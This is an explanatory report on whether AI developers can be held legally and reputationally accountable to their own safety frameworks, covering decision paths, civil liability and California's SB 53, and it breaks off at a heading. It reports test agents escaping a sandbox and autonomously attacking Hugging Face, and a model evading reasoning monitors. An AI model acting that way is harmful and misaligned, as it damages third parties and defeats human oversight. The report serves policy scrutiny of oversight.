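# Legal and reputational accountability when AI developers break their own safety commitments

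## What have AI developers promised, and who decides whether they keep it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons or running large cyberattacks. The developer applies the framework itself and, for the most part, judges its own compliance. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and a California law, SB 53, has since made them compulsory for the largest developers. Whether anyone can hold a company or its executives to a framework depends partly on how precisely it is worded and whom it makes responsible.

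### How the practice spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That policy came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy matched safeguards to levels of capability and committed Anthropic to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level.

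The practice became an industry norm at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework, to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping these promises, but some have published frameworks that name nobody.

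The Seoul text was voluntary and carried no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed it but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as quoted by Tech Monitor. At the earlier Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

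METR later counted twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. GovAI describes these company documents as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. As a result, some developers now keep two sets of documents, one voluntary and one for legal compliance. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its Californian and European obligations, but it says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents. Anyone checking what a company has promised may therefore have to read both sets, and the stricter commitment may be in the voluntary one.

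### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart. It defines the "severe harm" it addresses as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas where a model might contribute to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

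In each area, the framework sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra precautions apply. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

The developer then runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. Certain scores, fixed in advance, suggest that a threshold may be near. Staff can add slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The results go into a report, and an internal committee decides what they mean. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report sets out the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains.

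The last part sets the conditions for going ahead. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows these rules in use. By 18 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and it paused work on the model. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed the designation, its first at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for release. The threshold did have consequences, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself writes down a standard that it considers good enough.

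Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic has replaced its old pause rule with a roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that explains why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It still promises to delay, but only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

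None of this prevents a company from pausing voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) added wording to make clear that it can pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. But outsiders have much less basis for holding a company to account when pausing is optional than they would if it were required.

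### Vague criteria and missing decision-makers

A safety promise can have loose criteria. OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", and under its Frontier Governance Framework the finding that a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June makes release depend on whether risks are "acceptable", but sets no numerical limit for any of them. The version published ten months earlier (xAI, 2025) had advertised "quantitative thresholds". Anthropic says its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments".

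A promise is easier to check when it includes a number. Anthropic's early policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and in a 2024 review of its own record, the company reported that the latest round had finished three days late. Anyone could have found the same by counting the days, but outsiders could not establish in that way that OpenAI had failed to minimise a risk sufficiently.

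The companies have a reasonable case for leaving some of their criteria open. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will reveal a dangerous capability or which safeguards will contain it, and a rigid rule written in 2024 could easily be targeting the wrong thing by 2026. In its policy, Anthropic also openly acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". But while the criteria stay open, the company that wants to release the model also decides what they mean.

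The other gap is in the decision path, the sequence of people and bodies that assess a model, approve its use and can stop it. xAI's two-sentence section on governance refers to "internal governance structures and practices" and to legal and compliance reviews, without naming a committee, office or person. Elsewhere, the document mentions "risk owners" who monitor for incidents, but it does not identify them or give them power over a release.

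OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same phrase about internal structures and assigns legal compliance to two corporate entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited. On its own, it would leave almost the same gap. But unlike xAI's text, it refers readers to a document that says who makes deployment decisions, an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

A promise is a loosely governed commitment if the company leaves the standard open or doesn't say who decides whether it has been met. A promise can have one gap without the other. OpenAI names its decision-maker but leaves the standard open, and a company could also publish a strict numerical limit without saying who checks it.

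### Who decides at each company

The table sets out the decision paths of seven developers, all Seoul signatories. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but was still applying the framework to Astra in September. The last four rows, for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, are based on texts from 2025, and any of these companies may have changed its rules since. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives the dates for Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon published their texts in February 2025.

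| Developer and version | Who assesses | Who approves | Who can stop | Must it disclose exceptions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group (internal) | Chief executive or a delegate | The same; the board can reverse a decision | Only when it loosens safeguards because a rival lacks them |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | In-house experts, with outside review in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same, by withholding approval | Yes, noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report |
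| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Not named | Not named | Not named | No general rule; incident reports where the law requires them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | In-house evaluators | Internal governance bodies | The same | No general rule; aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, version 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Research and product teams, other reviewers as needed | An unspecified leadership team | The same | No rule stated |
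| Microsoft, February 2025 | In-house evaluators | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The same | No rule stated |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team, reporting to senior executives and lawyers | Senior leadership | The same | No rule stated; publishes evaluation information at launch |

A fuller decision process is not always a stronger check. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and may decide without the group's involvement. Only the board's safety committee sits above the chief executive. Under the framework, the board "may" reverse a decision, but the framework does not specify when it should. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff beneath the group, in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still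 exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Anthropic gives slightly more people a say in the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sound. The main weakness is probably that the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the policy and approves decisions under it.

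An outsider cannot begin this kind of analysis for xAI. The company received a failing grade and fell from fourth to seventh place in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic came first. The index covers much more than decision paths, so the grade is only weak evidence about this one gap.

### Companies, executives and the people who can sue

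In American law a company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It can sign contracts and own property, and it is liable for its own wrongs, including most of those its employees commit in the course of their work. Directors supervise the company as members of its board, and officers, such as the chief executive, manage the business. Directors and officers are not automatically liable when the company breaks the law. A claimant who wants to hold one of them liable has to show what that person did or failed to do. This is why lawyers are interested in decision paths. A claimant can start with the chief executive if a document says "the chief executive approves", but has to work out who was responsible from emails and testimony if it mentions only "governance structures".

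Most cases that could arise from a broken framework would be civil. In a civil case, one party asks a court for money or for an order to do something or stop doing it, and usually has to show that its version of events is more likely than not. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison for a person or a fine for a company. Civil penalties fall between the two and are easily confused with criminal fines. A company pays them to the state for breaking a rule, but nobody goes to prison over them.

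Suppose a developer's framework promises a bioweapons test before every release, and the developer releases a model without one. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf if a statute covers the conduct, often without proving that anyone lost money. A customer generally has to show a personal loss, perhaps the price of a subscription bought because of the safety claims. An investor might argue that false assurances inflated the share price. Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company. Someone with no loss and no shares will generally have no case, because a published framework is not ordinarily a contract with the public.

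### Two opposing claims

Some critics hold that loose wording protects everyone involved. A claimant has to identify a duty and then an act that breached it. If the duty is to keep risks "acceptable", and the company decides what is acceptable, then by releasing a model the company also decides that it has met the duty. If the document names nobody, the claimant cannot easily say who made the mistake. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) support part of this argument in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined what the framework requires and what it merely allows, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. The Next Web made a similar complaint in August 2026, after OpenAI had put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20%. It wrote that, until the revised framework appeared, this was "the only number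 anyone can hold OpenAI to".

The opposing claim is that publishing even a loose commitment creates legal and reputational risk. Customers, investors and officials can compare what a company said about its practices with what it did. Liability under laws against misleading statements depends on whether the audience was deceived, not on whether the company broke a clause. Even the loosest frameworks contain some plain statements of fact. For example, xAI says in its document that its evaluations "are a precondition for release of our models for public use". If xAI released a model without running them, that sentence would be false, and the vagueness of "acceptable" would not protect the company. Leaving out names may not protect executives much either, since a claimant who finds no one named in the document will probably start with the chief executive and the board.

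The two claims conflict less than they appear to. The first is strongest where a claimant must prove that the company fell short of its own standard, and the second where the claimant need only prove that the company misdescribed what it was doing. Much therefore depends on what a particular law requires the claimant to prove, and on whether anyone outside the company can find out what happened inside it.

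## How can anyone tell that a framework has been broken?

People who accuse a developer of breaking its safety framework can mean quite different things, and some of these accusations are much easier to prove than others. Five situations often get lumped together:

- A plain breach: the developer promised something definite, such as an evaluation before every release, and did not do it.
- A disputed reading: people broadly agree on what happened, but the wording leaves room for argument about whether the promise covered it.
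- A missed deadline or missing document: the company said it would publish or finish something by a certain date, and the date passed.
- A rule rewritten before it bites: the company changes the promise before it has to keep it, so its later conduct complies with the new text.
- A case outsiders cannot judge: the answer depends on test results or internal decisions that the company has not published.

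One episode can involve several of these, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their skill accurately. OpenAI had not told the agents to target Hugging Face, as it later stressed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

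Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part the following week. OpenAI first named two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. In a fuller report on 26 August, it attributed most of the activity to an internal research model it had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

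An attack like this does not automatically breach the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI's obligations depend on which capability threshold the model has crossed. If it is a research model, the framework may not apply at all. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. Among internal systems, it covers agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even if OpenAI never deploys it, so the critics concentrated on that level.

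### Had the models reached "Critical"?

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". In either case, OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" applies.

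Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model appeared to meet the threshold and asked whether OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, also thought that the models met it on "a plain reading". He said the models had worked on their own over a weekend, trying different lines of attack and exploiting several unknown flaws.

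But Johnston conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" is open to dispute. It might require a model to exploit the most serious kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. If the agents used only lesser flaws against Hugging Face, OpenAI could say that the agents had not shown the required ability. OpenAI could also dispute the words "many" and "critical systems", since the agents attacked one outside company and a host for AI models may not count as critical.

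The concession applies only to the test of finding flaws. The critics probably have a better case under the test of strategy, which does not mention severity levels or require many targets. The agents had a general goal and worked out how to attack Hugging Face without being told to attack it. OpenAI would have to reply that the attack was not "novel" or that Hugging Face was not "hardened", and the threshold gives no measure for either word. The framework also treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what it can do, so one attack that did not involve the most serious kind of flaw is weak evidence that the model could not have exploited one.

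OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. On 7 August, the company said it had evaluated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated them High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not rated the research model Critical. OpenAI did not explain why in either announcement. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had argued in July that if the incident fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. His demand seems fair, because OpenAI wrote the threshold and holds the test results.

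People had complained about the wording before the incident. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, called the lower cybersecurity threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high". A high threshold makes some sense for a rule that can stop a company's main work, but it also allows a model to do serious damage without triggering the rule.

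Johnston's second complaint concerned the High level, which OpenAI admits GPT-5.6 Sol had reached. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had argued that this requirement applies only to models able to work alone for long periods, but the July agents reportedly worked alone for days.

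The public evidence does not prove that the incident was a breach, and how to read the framework is disputed. An accuser also has to specify which document OpenAI allegedly broke, because OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. This dispute is about the Preparedness Framework.

### Did OpenAI halt Astra?

OpenAI soon had to apply the same rule to another model. On the night of 6 August, it concluded it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. The next day it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

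Other pauses overlapped with this one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model improves through trial and feedback. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

Whether this counts as halting development is debatable. OpenAI describes delaying "parts of" Astra's development, and some training and testing continued under the tighter controls. On a strict reading, a promise to halt development means stopping all of it. OpenAI could reply that the duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that until 1 September it had said only that Astra might have. When it made the designation official that day, it also said that Astra's safeguards were already good enough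 for release, so by then it saw no need to halt development.

The rule's weakness is that it does not say when the duty begins. It could begin when a model acquires the dangerous ability, or only when OpenAI recognises that it has. Under the second, more lenient reading, a company could carry on for as long as it had not decided whether the model had the ability. With Astra, OpenAI acted on a suspicion, so it did not fully exploit this gap. It says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

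The standard for ending the halt is just as unclear. OpenAI published test results in September that supported releasing Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say in the announcement what result would have been too poor for release.

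OpenAI judged that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, although some of the evidence suggested otherwise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers push it to. Someone could make a good case on safety grounds that OpenAI's decision was wrong, but would struggle to show that it broke the framework.

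### Rules rewritten before they bite

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. It said it was rewriting the framework because more capable models need monitoring, alignment work and security throughout training as well as at release. It also said it intended to involve outside organisations.

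OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices centre on structured safety documentation, which OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

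OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November, is the best indication of what its new framework might contain. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and assigns different safeguards to each stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions made along the way. If OpenAI keeps "may" in the new framework, the group's role will be less definite than it is now, since the 2025 text makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards for each deployment. In the overview's one numerical promise, OpenAI says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

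Rewriting a framework does not breach it, and OpenAI released Astra under the old rules. Rewriting is more worrying when it removes a promise that was about to constrain the company. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, KQED reports. The index assesses nine companies. Anyone can check such a finding by comparing the old and new texts, but the finding does not show that any of the four companies broke a promise while it was in force.

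The companies give reasons for these changes. Anthropic cites its argument against stopping alone. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the 2025 revision as streamlining the levels. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks, which Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that such risks mostly need solutions across society and do not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would address them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

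That explanation is plausible, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot. But OpenAI wrote both the definition of severe harm and the list of risks, and after the change its framework no longer required it to test for persuasion before a release.

Timing is probably the best clue to whether a company has changed a rule for its own convenience. If a company drops a threshold just as its models approach it, its stated reason for the change deserves much less trust. But the company is usually the first to know how close its models are to the threshold, and it may not disclose this.

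### Late and missing documents

A missed deadline is harder to dispute. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out that the deadline passed on 10 May with nothing published, and TechCrunch reported this in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (2025). The draft was a poor substitute because it applied only to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing. The company released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and published the finished framework in August.

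xAI's delay is now history, but it is a good example of a failure that outsiders can prove. Critics could make a similar complaint when Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the model. The Seoul commitments allow the same kind of check, and the Midas Project has kept a public tracker of them. METR's count of twelve published frameworks means that at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not produced one by then.

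In the Anthropic and xAI cases, lateness was the easiest thing to prove, but it is only loosely related to risk. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 made its models more dangerous. xAI's delay was more serious because it released a major model without a finished framework.

### What systematic audits measure

Most accusations concern a single company and come from its critics. Audits that apply the same criteria to many companies are less open to the charge of singling one out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of compliance. It covers sixteen companies that had signed up to eight commitments brokered by the White House from 2023 onwards, including promises to test models before release and to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model.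 It scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored sixteen companies on their commitments, using what they had publicly disclosed about their behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

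A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security. The eleven zeros are therefore good evidence that those companies do not show whether they keep their promises, but much weaker evidence that they break them. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, because a full description would help thieves. But a company could let an independent auditor confirm that protections exist without publishing how they work.

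*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development were among the elements most often missing.

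This audit grades companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a company could score badly despite keeping every promise it made. It could also improve its compliance by promising less. A ranking based only on broken promises would therefore favor the companies that promise least. The AI Safety Index partly avoids this problem because it grades companies on more than whether they follow their own rules.

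### What outsiders cannot see

The evidence that would show whether a developer has broken its most serious promises usually stays inside the company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in August that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been running monitoring on it. Nobody could have learned from the framework that this monitoring was missing. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. No law required the others to tell the public, and KQED noted that their silence did not mean they had had no failures.

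OpenAI promises to publish information about its tests for "major deployments", including the results for each category of risk and its reasons for going ahead, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise this information. The promise did not cover the research model behind most of the July attack, because that model was not planned for release.

Outside investigators can fill part of this gap. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each produced an independent report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he would give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

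Employees can find out more than outsiders. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Any employee can also propose that the company disclose an incident. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree about whether to disclose it.

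## What does California's SB 53 penalise, and does loose wording escape it?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the state fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law sets almost no safety standards of its own, so a company has few safety requirements to meet if its framework promises little. But the law also penalises false statements and missing documents, and loose wording offers less protection against those penalties.

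### What a large developer must write and do

Most of SB 53 applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that, with their affiliates, had combined revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" are a real change from the Seoul commitments, which had no legal force. A company breaks the law if it publishes a framework and never puts it into practice, or if it has good procedures but skips them for one release.

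The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choosing the safeguards that follow, reviewing both before releasing a model or using it heavily in-house, and handling the risk that a model escapes oversight during internal use. They also include security for unreleased model weights, outside assessors, incidents and internal governance. But the company decides where the thresholds lie and how strong the safeguards are. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach" and acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards.

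SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets up internal governance practices to ensure that it carries out the rest of its framework. The company does not have to name an official or a committee, or say who can stop a release. xAI's two-sentence governance section, which identifies no decision-maker, may therefore be enough. The attorney general could argue that a company has not described its practices if it only says that it has some. That seems fair, but at most it would make xAI describe the process more fully, which xAI could do without naming anybody.

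SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under SB 53, the incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

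That difference is probably one reason OpenAI has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 requires it to comply only with this document and that its Preparedness Framework is voluntary. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that both documents fit that definition. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, a company could avoid a legal duty to honour its strictest promises by putting them in the voluntary document.

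A company can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On its face, this lets a company loosen a rule, release a model and only then publish the new rule, as long as it does so within 30 days of the change.

Each new or substantially modified model needs a transparency report. In it, a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years,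 so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

### Two rules against false statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither rule is limited to the documents that the law requires, so a false claim in a blog post, an interview or a voluntary document could be a violation.

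SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception applies only if the company believed the statement and a sensible person with the same information would have believed it too. Loose wording helps a company meet the second condition, because when a promise allows several readings, it is easier to defend any one of them as reasonable.

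The penalty clause is narrower than the first of these prohibitions because it applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and lied about the model's catastrophic risks would break SB 53 but owe no penalty under it.

### How much a violation costs

A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or submit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The clause provides no penalty for individuals, so any liability for a chief executive who ordered staff to ignore the framework would have to come from other laws.

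For a company right at the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. If a developer had annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue. That developer would have to pay the maximum for 200 violations to lose 1% of its annual revenue.

SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, so how a court would do it is unsettled. Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, and adds the safeguard 100 days later. The developer would owe at most $1 million if the release is one violation, but up to $100 million if each day is a separate violation. A court might also count each missing safeguard or each false statement. Even $100 million is only 0.5% of $20 billion, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a leading developer, though the accompanying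 investigation and publicity might.

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first offence, or $10 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs, and 30% for later offences. The penalties would have applied only if a developer had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop, whereas SB 53's penalty clause mentions only financial penalties.

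### How legislators softened the bill

Wiener also wrote SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it into a transparency bill based on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). By September, legislators had narrowed it again. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise says the changes addressed opponents' concerns.

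Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, limited certain incident reports to cases of actual harm, and dropped independent audits.

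The audits would have dealt most directly with loose wording, because an outside auditor would have had to decide what a promise required and whether the company had kept it. But they would not have begun until 2030, too late to settle any dispute in 2026. The good-faith exception and the lower penalty applied as soon as the law came into force.

Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI lobbied against it. Wiener defends the compromise, telling KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". The governor had vetoed SB 1047, so a stronger bill might well not have become law.

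### Could other people enforce it indirectly?

A customer cannot sue for SB 53's penalties but might try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The "unlawful" part lets a claimant base a case on a company's breach of another law. The customer would argue that the developer violated SB 53 by not complying with its own framework, and therefore violated the UCL.

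SB 53 gives this argument some support. It lets only the attorney general seek "a civil penalty described in this section", but that restriction does not mention other remedies. Section 5, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer would reply that legislators deliberately gave enforcement to one official, since they wrote a right to sue into the whistleblower provisions and could have given customers one too.

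The customer's argument fits the wording better, though a court could still accept the developer's. The customer would also need to have lost money because of the breach, which would be hard to show if the developer had skipped a safety test and nothing had gone wrong. The UCL might be more useful against smaller developers, because they can break SB 53 without owing a penalty under it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

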